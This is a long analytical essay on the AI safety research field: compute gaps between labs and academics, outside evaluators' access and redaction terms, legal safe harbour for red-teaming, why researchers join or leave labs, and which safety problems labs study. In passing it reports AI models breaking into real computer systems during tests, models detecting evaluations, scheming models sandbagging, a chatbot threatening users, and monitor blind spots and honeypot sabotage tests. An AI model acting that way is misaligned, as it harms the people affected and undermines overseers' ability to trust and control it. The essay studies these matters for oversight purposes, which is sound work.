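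The biggest open-weight models are also expensive to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher would need at least seven of them just to load the model.

### How much compute each side has

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at a time. The survey also found that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

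Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the labs' compute in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| Lab, December 2025 | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Epoch often has to base its estimates on developers' electricity capacity or spending.

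Dividing these totals by four would overstate the gap, because OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve customers, and safety researchers have to share the rest with everyone who is developing and training new models. That remaining half is about 870,000 H100 equivalents. As a rough calculation, if 2% of it went to the 200 or so people in safety jobs there, each would have about 87, or 22 times the academic's four. The 2% is a guess, though the reported share for the Superalignment team was similarly small.

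The gap in compute between academics and the labs has probably widened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. An academic who had four GPUs in 2023 would have needed about 68 two years later to keep pace.

There are fewer figures for nonprofits. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for Epoch's compute budget. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that would rent about 27 H100s for a year. Epoch AI mainly studies trends in AI, so this is only a loose guide to what an alignment group can afford.

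In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot gives universities, nonprofits and small businesses access to AI compute. Lawfare describes it as a partnership between the government and 26 companies and nonprofits. But public compute doesn't necessarily reach the researchers who have the least of it. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national systems.

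### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the labs employ 41% of technical safety researchers, which is close to the highest estimate from the headcounts. Suppose also that each lab researcher has 25 times the compute of an outsider, and that a person's output rises with the square root of their compute. A lab researcher then produces five times as much as an outsider. Out of every 100 researchers, the 41 at the labs produce 205 units of research and the 59 outside produce 59, so the labs produce about 78% of the total.

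More generally, let *s* be the labs' share of researchers and *r* the compute per lab researcher divided by the compute per outside researcher. If each researcher's output is proportional to their compute raised to the power *a* (0.5 for a square root), the labs' share of output is *s* × *r*^*a* / (*s* × *r*^*a* + 1 − *s*).

| Labs' share of researchers | Compute ratio | Power | Labs' share of output |
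|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 25 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 41% | 25 | 0 | 41% |
| 41% | 25 | 0.25 | 61% |
| 41% | 25 | 1 | 95% |
| 41% | 4 | 0.5 | 58% |
| 41% | 100 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 15% | 25 | 0.5 | 47% |

The answer depends heavily on the power relating compute to research output, which nobody has measured for alignment research. It must be near zero for someone who proves theorems and much higher for someone who trains large models for experiments. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers on language processing, offers a little indirect evidence. Papers with industry authors reported more GPU capacity, but greater resources did not guarantee greater influence. However, only about half of the papers from 2025 reported both the type and number of GPUs, and influence isn't the same as output.

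If the square-root formula is about right, giving each outsider ten times as much compute would cut the labs' share of the field's output from 78% to 52% and raise total output by nearly half. But the formula assumes that outsiders can do the same studies as lab researchers, only fewer of them. More compute doesn't help an outsider study a model's activations if the model's owner won't share them.

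### How outsiders get access

Advice is the easiest thing for a lab to give. Shah and Farquhar report that DeepMind's AGI safety team advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. That is a lot for one team, and the advice probably saves many newcomers from months on a dead end. Shah and Farquhar don't say how many of the projects used models that Google had not released. Mentors from the labs can give similar help to fellows at programmes such as MATS, who can run their experiments on open-weight models.

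Several labs also run researcher programmes, which offer free credits or deeper access to selected applicants. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, complain that these programmes often don't notify rejected applicants, and that knowing someone at OpenAI seems to help. OpenAI also has a network of outside testers it has vetted. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI commissions their work and decides who does what, and some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. This arrangement leaves testers little room to pursue their own questions.

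Specialist evaluators get much more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their raw chains of thought, and received non-public information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, but it accepts free model use from the companies, which also supports its research and engineering.

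Outside model evaluation depends heavily on developers' cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The three done without company involvement all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release the weights of many of their models.

Apollo Research has tested models for several labs, including Gemini 3 for Google DeepMind. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It cited growing market demand for its research and evaluations, and was setting up a separate team to sell products such as monitoring for AI agents. This could make Apollo less dependent on donors, but if the labs become important customers, it will have another reason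 to stay on good terms with them. Apollo said it had introduced new governance rules to protect its mission.

Government institutes negotiate their own agreements with labs. The UK AI Security Institute has tested DeepMind's models since November 2023. In December 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a memorandum of understanding that expanded the relationship from testing to research. DeepMind promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and to publish joint reports. DeepMind and the institute have since studied the practical difficulties of monitoring AI agents at a frontier lab. Such memorandums are usually not binding contracts, and the announcement doesn't explain what would happen if only one side wanted to publish a result.

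*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that third parties' access to frontier systems still depends on the developers' discretion, and that few outsiders can see model internals, source code, training data or internal test results. A company can close an account, exclude an evaluator from testing its next model or decline to renew an agreement. Regulation is starting to limit this discretion. The European code commits its signatories to independent external evaluation of their models, and an Illinois law requires annual outside audits of large developers, but neither gives a particular researcher the right to access a particular model.

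### Who approves what evaluators publish

Access also comes with secrecy. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Their colleagues may be unable to check the work or build on it.

In 2025, OpenAI reviewed METR's reports before publication. One of them reviewed how OpenAI had tested its open-weight model gpt-oss for dangers. METR (2025) disclosed that it kept all its conclusions in that report but removed a comparison between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI responded to one of its recommendations, so this small cut left readers with less evidence about whether the company had acted on outside advice.

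METR won better terms in 2026. The four companies in its pilot had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft only as a courtesy, a week before publication. They could still redact non-public information about themselves, and until they approved the use of that information, they could leave without anyone being told. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's dependence on good relations with the companies influenced the design of the pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also acknowledges that METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly supported nor very relevant to its main assessment.

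METR stands by its conclusions, and its willingness to describe these compromises makes the report more credible. The compromises would still be a serious problem if a company's conduct were bad enough to end the relationship. An evaluator that can lose its access has to consider how a harsh report would affect its next report, and the public can't tell how many claims the evaluator left out.

The next step may be embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research argues this is necessary because testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

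Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, want the evaluator to control the text of its reports and publish them at least quarterly. The company could redact only sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected its conclusions. They also propose requiring companies to give a specific reason when they refuse a request for information. This would help a good deal, because an evaluator can't tell from an unexplained refusal whether the company is protecting a trade secret or hiding a failure.

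### Legal protection for uninvited testing

Many researchers test released models without an agreement with the developer, and may break the terms of service by doing so. Companies generally forbid users to trick a model into producing dangerous or abusive output, but researchers studying its safeguards have to try this. The company can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue.

Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended one artist who had shown that its model could reproduce copyrighted images. Longpre and colleagues also described researchers who chose to study milder attacks, or shared results only with friends, because they didn't know how a company would react.

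Their evidence is mostly informal, from conversations among themselves and with colleagues, and they kept most of the suspensions anonymous. They also acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. So it is hard to know how much research the terms have prevented, though even rare bans can worry researchers whose other projects depend on the same account.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws, which usually means keeping a flaw confidential for up to 90 days after reporting it. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also avoid suspending their accounts. To tell researchers from criminals, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies approve applicants in advance, or it could offer an independent appeal after a suspension.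 Longpre and colleagues say the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, because a company embarrassed by a finding has a reason to doubt the researcher's motives.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour in March 2024, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also argued for one. OpenAI extended its existing protection to some academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if others sue them over it.

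The proposal would place little burden on the labs, because it protects only people who follow the rules, and a criminal who misused a model would remain liable. But it would do fairly little to reduce the larger imbalance, because it covers models already on sale. A safe harbour protects a researcher who prompts Claude but doesn't entitle them to Claude's weights or Anthropic's internal logs.

### The labs' reasons for refusing

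The labs have better reasons to refuse deeper access than to threaten researchers with bans. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and a helpful-only version would help hackers as readily as testers. Researchers have even used log-probabilities to work out parts of a closed model's architecture. Weights are the most sensitive, because anyone who steals them has the whole model and can remove its safeguards.

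Another worry is that an evaluator who visits several labs may unintentionally carry commercial secrets from one to another. Outside assessments also carry legal risk, because a court can order a company to hand over an outside investigator's findings, as happened to the bank Capital One after a data breach. They also take up the time of engineers and security staff, sometimes just before a launch.

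Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, because a model trained on the questions would pass without being any safer.

Most of these problems have partial solutions. A company can let researchers run approved experiments through an interface while the weights stay on its servers, or have them work in its offices on its own computers. It can also require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues note that if such rules are strict enough, an embedded evaluator might be less likely to pass on secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

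Security concerns are a strong reason not to hand out model weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse supervised access. They justify removing a dangerous detail from a report, but not letting a company control the report's conclusions. Limited staff time is harder to get around. A lab can support a few evaluators well but not hundreds of academics, so even a generous lab would have to choose among them.

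## Why researchers join the labs, and why some leave

Many people enter technical safety research through a fellowship, a few months of paid work under an experienced mentor. Many mentors work at frontier labs, and the labs hire many fellows. Newcomers therefore often come into contact with a lab early in their careers, even when a charity pays for their training.

### From fellowship to job

The largest fellowship programme is MATS, a nonprofit that began in late 2021. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part. The autumn 2026 fellowship lasts ten weeks and pays $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and a compute budget of $8,000 a month. Mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Philanthropic funders, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy,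 provide most of the money. The analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in the summer 2026 round.

MATS says that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, put the figure at 80% in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, though this included people living on research grants. Neither figure separates labs from nonprofits, so they don't show which gains more, but alumni have gone to both. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored both Nina Panickssery and Marius Hobbhahn. Panickssery later joined Anthropic, while Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which he says almost certainly would not exist without MATS.

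Anthropic's own programme offers a much more direct route into the company. It started as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic says more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Fellows work for four months, with a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. They choose from project ideas that Anthropic researchers pitch, and develop them with a mentor. They mostly use open-weight models and public interfaces, so they have much the same tools as an outsider but work on questions Anthropic has proposed.

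More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full time on safety. If 150 to 200 fellows have finished, at least 53 to 70 have joined. McAleese's 2025 list included only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, so the fellowship is probably one of the main sources of growth in its safety staff.

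Fellowships matter so much because employers put great weight on having worked with a candidate. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they learned more from a trusted colleague's recommendation than from credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS has an interest in this conclusion, but its alumni give similar accounts. Of the 123 who answered a survey, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary, so successful alumni are probably overrepresented.

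A lab that supplies mentors to a fellowship can watch promising people work for months before it makes an offer. At MATS, philanthropists have paid most of the cost of this trial period.

### What each employer pays

Kidd thinks safety researchers at frontier labs pay "no tax at all" for choosing safety, since they earn the same as other researchers there. He does think researchers give up pay when they work at nonprofits. The figures below come from both adverts and estimates, so small differences between them mean little.

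| Position | Yearly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-lab researcher, typical | about $1 million | Epoch AI's estimate, 2026 |
| Anthropic, alignment research | $350,000–500,000, plus equity | Advert, early 2026 |
| Frontier lab, junior software engineer | about $350,000 | Kidd's estimate, January 2026 |
| METR, research | $250,000–450,000 | Advert, March 2026 |
| Anthropic fellow | about $200,000 | Weekly stipend over a full year, 2026 |
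| FAR.AI, research scientist | $100,000–170,000 | Kidd's estimate, January 2026 |
| MATS fellow | $60,000, plus housing and meals | Monthly stipend over a full year, autumn 2026 |
| University postdoctoral researcher | about $50,000 | Epoch AI's estimate, 2026 |

The gap is widest for universities. A postdoctoral researcher who took Anthropic's alignment post would earn seven to ten times as much, and even a temporary fellowship there pays at four times the university rate. Someone who chooses METR over Anthropic gives up mainly equity. (Kidd warned that his figure for FAR.AI might be out of date.)

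Equity can also make leaving expensive. Anthropic employees must stay six months before their shares vest and become theirs to keep, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Someone who doubts the company's direction after four months has a strong financial reason to stay two more.

Money is only part of the attraction. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic seemed to have drawn some leading engineers from its rivals through its commitment to safety, flexible working and the popularity of its models. The gap in compute between labs and universities may matter less to early-career researchers than its size suggests. Kidd said that most MATS fellows spent far less than the $12,000 each could then apply for, and that hardly any were short of compute. But their projects last only a few months, and people who need a lot of compute may choose other programmes.

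### Carlsmith's argument for working inside

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, after nearly seven years studying the risks of advanced AI. His new job was to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he thought his background in philosophy suited him to the job, and that he wanted to see how AI development worked in practice after years of writing about it from a distance.

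More generally, Carlsmith argues that labs can do some useful things that others can't do as well, or at all. They can run alignment experiments on frontier models and share the results, show the public alarming model behaviour, set an example for the industry, and use large amounts of AI labour for safety research once models are good enough. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs the harm it does by speeding up the race. He is less sure of this than he would like, and he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic acting well at great cost to its business.

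Carlsmith thinks a person can do good work at a harmful institution, so he doesn't think the decision to work at a lab depends on whether the company does more good than harm overall. He believes some safety researchers at companies he trusts less than Anthropic are doing good work. He also doesn't think that everyone who wants to slow AI down should work outside the labs, because researchers would need to develop better safety methods during any pause, and a lab can itself support regulation or provide credible evidence of danger.

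Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already have too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the field exposed if one institution goes wrong. He accepts that he is adding to this problem because he thinks he is more useful at Anthropic than elsewhere.

He also worries about his independence. He negotiated the freedom to write without approval, except when writing about his own work at Anthropic, but he expects informal pressure and new demands on his time. His colleagues might change his views, and his equity might make him less willing to press for decisions that would hurt the company commercially. His presence could also lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should, even though he puts the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He is also unsure whether he could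 do more good in another job.

Carlsmith's essay argues that his particular work belongs at Anthropic because the people who train Claude are the ones who can use a better description of how it should behave. One reader wrote that the essay looked like a full justification for turning the job down, which is unfair because it overlooks this argument. But the argument applies less well to an interpretability researcher who could test most of their ideas on an open-weight model. Even for his own project, Carlsmith acknowledges the objection that most of the danger comes from models that disobey such a description, however well written.

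### Bengio's argument for leaving

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, made the opposite case in October 2026. His open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addresses researchers he trained or influenced. Bengio writes that he dismissed warnings about AI for years because he wanted to continue work he loved, and he asks his readers whether they might be doing the same.

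He mainly argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He says the companies have given safety research too low a priority, and that their chief executives talk about the danger but act as though they have no choice. He rejects the argument that a company must reach self-improving AI before China or a less responsible competitor does, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build it safely. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time.

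Bengio acknowledges "real reasons to continue" at a lab, above all access to vastly more information and resources. This is a large concession, because a researcher who leaves may lose the ability to study the systems that worry them most and can no longer tell colleagues about a problem before a launch. Bengio responds that people can build safer AI elsewhere, including at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, which has government funding. He is therefore recruiting as well as giving advice, though this creates no more of a conflict of interest than a lab researcher's equity does.

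Bengio's argument is strongest for researchers who make models more capable, because progress would probably slow if enough of them left. A safety researcher's departure is less likely to slow progress, and it could leave the next model less safe. It would help mainly if the researcher did better work outside the lab, or if their safety work was reassuring the public and colleagues enough to keep the race going. Bengio's letter offers little evidence on either point.

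Some evidence suggests that employees can influence a company from inside. Maria Curi reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) that OpenAI researchers and employees say they helped push the company towards supporting regulation. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, and its president dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. It is hard to say how much the researchers achieved, because OpenAI attributes its policy positions mainly to what it sees in its own technology, and political pressure was also growing.

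Researchers' influence also depends on the possibility that they will leave. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation to retain top researchers. The threat of leaving would carry less weight if nobody resigned over safety, so researchers who follow Bengio's advice may give more influence to those who follow Carlsmith's.

### The departures of autumn 2026

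Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted the most attention. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and not on a safety team (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). He feared that the labs were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He told Axios that models were becoming harder to monitor and could often detect when they were being tested, and that competition would push companies to cut corners.

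He objected to where the race was heading, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He left after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, although he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He did not announce a new job in the interview. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with his warning but stayed at the company.

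Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) about two weeks after leaving the team to join METR. The essay argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. Benton would like companies to hold AI progress at roughly its current pace, but doubts that governments will find the will to restrain them while only insiders can see what the newest systems do. At METR, Benton wants to show that independent checks on the companies are possible. Josh Engels also moved to METR, from Google DeepMind.

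David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. He also objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing the problems it finds, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" that grow with the models' abilities (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

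These reasons have different implications for where research should be done. Robinson's complaint is about how one company works, and a better-run lab might have satisfied him. Benton's complaint is about the whole industry, and the job Benton wants has to be independent. Coxon's complaint would apply to any company in the race, whatever its safety team did.

### Whether more people are now leaving than joining

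Four departures in one season are not enough to show a change in the net flow. Only Benton and Engels are known to have gone from a lab to an independent research group. By comparison, if the estimate of 53 to 70 recruits is right, Anthropic's fellowship alone has supplied roughly three full-time safety staff a month since early 2025.

Such departures are not new. Fortune named eight researchers who left OpenAI's work on AGI safety in 2024, in addition to Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the frontier labs since 2023. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left and published a letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions, though CNN (2026) noted that he didn't say exactly why he left.

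Many well-known moves, like those of Leike and Scandinaro, are from one lab to another. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the AI researcher Noam Shazeer announced he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. Neither man is mainly known for safety work.

Two experienced hires can still matter a great deal to a small organisation. Benton and Engels would add 8% to METR's technical staff. They also know how labs work, which METR needs for its assessments inside companies. The departures may also dissuade other people from applying to the labs, which would only show up in later hiring.

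A proper measurement would track everyone who held a technical safety job on a given date, then count moves into and out of the labs and the first jobs of new researchers. Press reports can't substitute for this because they cover researchers who resign with a public warning but not fellows who quietly accept jobs at Anthropic.

### Would a lab hire someone equally good anyway?

People cite replacement as a reason both to work at a lab and to work elsewhere. Benton describes former colleagues who worry that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. But if the lab would otherwise hire someone just as skilled and careful, a researcher who joins adds little to its safety work and might contribute more elsewhere.

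The choice also depends on what the replacement would otherwise do. Suppose a researcher's work would be worth *v* at a lab and *u* at a nonprofit. If they turn the lab down, it hires someone else with probability *p*. That person's work would be worth *r* at the lab and *w* in the job they would otherwise have. Joining the lab is better for the field only if *v* − *u* is greater than *p* × (*r* − *w*). The table uses invented values of 100 for *v*, 50 for *u* and 90 for *r*.

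| Situation | *p* | *w* | Gain from joining the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement would otherwise have no safety job | 100% | 0 | −40 |
| The post is hard to fill | 30% | 0 | +23 |
| The replacement would leave a similar nonprofit | 100% | 45 | +5 |

The calculation leaves out the chance that the nonprofit could also find someone else. Including it would make joining the lab look better. The calculation also assumes that safety work at a lab is valuable. Anyone who thinks such work mainly helps the company race would choose a much lower *v*.

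The claim that labs can find someone equally good is fairly plausible for junior posts. MATS accepted about 5% of applicants in its summer 2026 round, and Kidd believed that the Anthropic Fellows programme had accepted only about 2%. Many of those applicants were surely unsuitable, but a lab's second choice for a junior job is probably not much worse than its first.

Replacement is much less plausible for senior posts. The managers MATS interviewed said that experienced people who could supervise others were scarce, and that this limited how many juniors they could take on. Kidd heard from hiring managers who had money and a clear need but still couldn't find people good enough. He believed that one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 people reporting to them in January 2026. A new senior researcher in such a team could make room for several junior ones, so losing one could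 reduce the team's output by far more than one person's work. Some larger organisations in the interviews had a fixed number of posts, which makes a replacement more likely.

If Kokotajlo was right that OpenAI's AGI safety staff nearly halved in 2024, the company did not promptly replace those who left. But it was also changing its research plans, so it may not have wanted to. It later filled one vacancy by hiring Scandinaro from Anthropic, which created a vacancy there.

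Better evidence would include how long safety posts stay open, whom the lab would have hired instead, and what those people went on to do. Researchers could also compare a team's output before and after a departure with that of similar teams that lost nobody. MATS may already have some useful data. In its summer 2026 round, it scored applicants to its main research track and let roughly the top 600 choose mentors. Comparing the later careers of applicants just above and below that cut-off would show how much the fellowship changes someone's prospects, and whether those who narrowly missed it do equally good research when given a chance elsewhere.

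## Which problems the labs choose to study

A safety researcher who joins a lab gets access to better models and more compute, but the company also influences what they work on. Labs tend to favour research that improves a product, protects their reputation or prepares them for regulation. Their existing tools and the beliefs of their staff also affect what they study. These factors explain much of what the labs published up to 2024, but they explain recent changes less well, because some independent groups with nothing to sell have moved in the same direction.

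### What three labs published from 2022 to mid-2024

The best baseline is Delaney, Guest and Williams's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which covers January 2022 to July 2024. They looked for research that could help developers build AI unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. A paper counted if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had put it on its website, or if the first author worked there. (Their first version missed some papers because of a fault in the code. The corrected version, from September 2024, has 80.)

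| Approach | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: training models on people's judgments, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability: turning a model's internal computations into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness: preventing failures on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
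| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing a model's tendency to gather power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI: getting models to report what they believe | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design: alternatives to today's methods that would be safer from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms: building misaligned models on purpose, to study them | 1 | 1% |
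| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Control: using a model safely even if it is misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The first two approaches account for 50 of the 80 papers. A zero doesn't necessarily mean that the labs published nothing on an approach, since each paper was counted in only one category and the search missed some relevant work. For example, it missed "Melting Pot 2.0", a paper about DeepMind's test suite for cooperation between AI agents, because the title contained none of the search terms. The count also excludes the labs' unpublished work.

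### How a lab's position selects problems

Human feedback probably comes first because it improves products, as ChatGPT showed. Even within this area, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to focus on methods that were ready to use. "Debate", in which two AIs argue and a person picks the winner, might one day help people supervise systems smarter than themselves, but it was years away from improving a chatbot.

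The same pressure discourages research that would limit what a model can do. An AI that manages a supply chain has to make long-term plans and pursue them persistently. A method that suppressed power-seeking might make it worse at both, so a company has less reason to pay for research on it.

Reputational concerns push labs towards studying failures that customers can see. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, an alter ego called "Sydney" threatened users, which better robustness might have prevented. But a company that deliberately trains a deceptive model, even a small one for an experiment, risks alarming headlines. Companies also have little reputational incentive to study multi-agent safety, because if systems from three companies interact and cause a disaster, it may be unclear which company to blame.

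Economic theory gives some support to the idea that labs neglect work whose benefits go to others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. In the model, competition generally pushes the product companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may spend too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates. This theoretical result concerns harms such as toxic output and misinformation, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment research.

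*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several needs of this kind, including agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities for outside testing, shared reporting of incidents, and hardware that would let a company prove it had kept a promise without revealing its secrets. A lab that worked on these alone would gain little. None of them is a category in the 2024 count, partly because Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out technical work on governance.

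Regulation mainly encourages labs to work on evaluations. Governments increasingly want proof that a model has passed safety tests, and a company that develops the tests itself can influence what they measure. It may know technical details that would improve a test, but it also has a reason to make the test easy to pass, and outside firms it pays have a similar reason. Delaney and colleagues therefore wanted governments and philanthropists to fund evaluations regardless of how many the labs produce.

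The law can also discourage research. If a company's own experiments show how its models could become deceptive, a court may more easily find the company negligent after an accident. The law could either encourage or discourage interpretability research. A lab that can explain its models will have an advantage under rules that require explanations, but its progress may encourage governments to write those rules.

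Public commitments also affect which problems labs study, and they suit some problems better than others. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. It would be much harder to set a deadline for finding out whether a future model will be honest.

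Accidents can quickly lead a lab to give a problem higher priority. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, after someone misconfigured an outside evaluator's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in earlier system cards, but the incidents made them more urgent.

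The models and tools available to researchers also influence which problems they study. A lab's staff can study how an unreleased model changes during training, which few outsiders can do, and can use the company's best models to speed up their research. A lab offers no such advantage to someone looking for an alternative to deep learning, the method behind all its products. This helps explain why safety by design had only two papers.

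A lab's values are the hardest of these influences to measure. Anthropic wrote roughly two-thirds of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect the company's history and values more than commercial incentives. They still left values out of their forecasts because they couldn't tell which kinds of research those values would favour and thought profit might matter more over time.

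### What the labs have since published in the gaps

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, but expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to stay neglected.

DeepMind and Anthropic have both published work on control. DeepMind has published a roadmap for it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a benchmark from May 2026 made of transcripts that exploit blind spots in AI monitors. In June, Anthropic described a way to test whether training can stop a scheming model from quietly doing poor work, for instance on alignment research. In July, it published a method related to unlearning, in which developers keep dual-use knowledge in separate modules that they can switch on or off, instead of deleting it.

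The labs have also done more work on power-seeking and related behaviour. Shah and Farquhar describe "honeypot" tests at DeepMind that give a model a chance to sabotage something, using real situations from deployment so that the model is less likely to notice the test. They think these tests might catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones.

The forecast for model organisms has held up less well. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment used models that the team had made malicious through training, and Anthropic researchers test their auditing tools on a model they deliberately misaligned. Delaney and colleagues did allow for this, since Anthropic staff had pioneered the approach and might continue it against the company's incentives. Commercial incentives may also have changed, because a lab that has to audit its models before release needs deliberately misaligned models to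 practise on.

Multi-agent safety shows less sign of change. It has no section of its own in Shah and Farquhar's summary, though other teams at DeepMind study how AI agents interact. Some foundational theory continues. DeepMind researchers proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that an observer can work out this model from the agent's behaviour. Delaney and colleagues would probably have put such work under safety by design. Measuring how far the shares have moved would require a new count using the same categories.

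### Risks that appear after release

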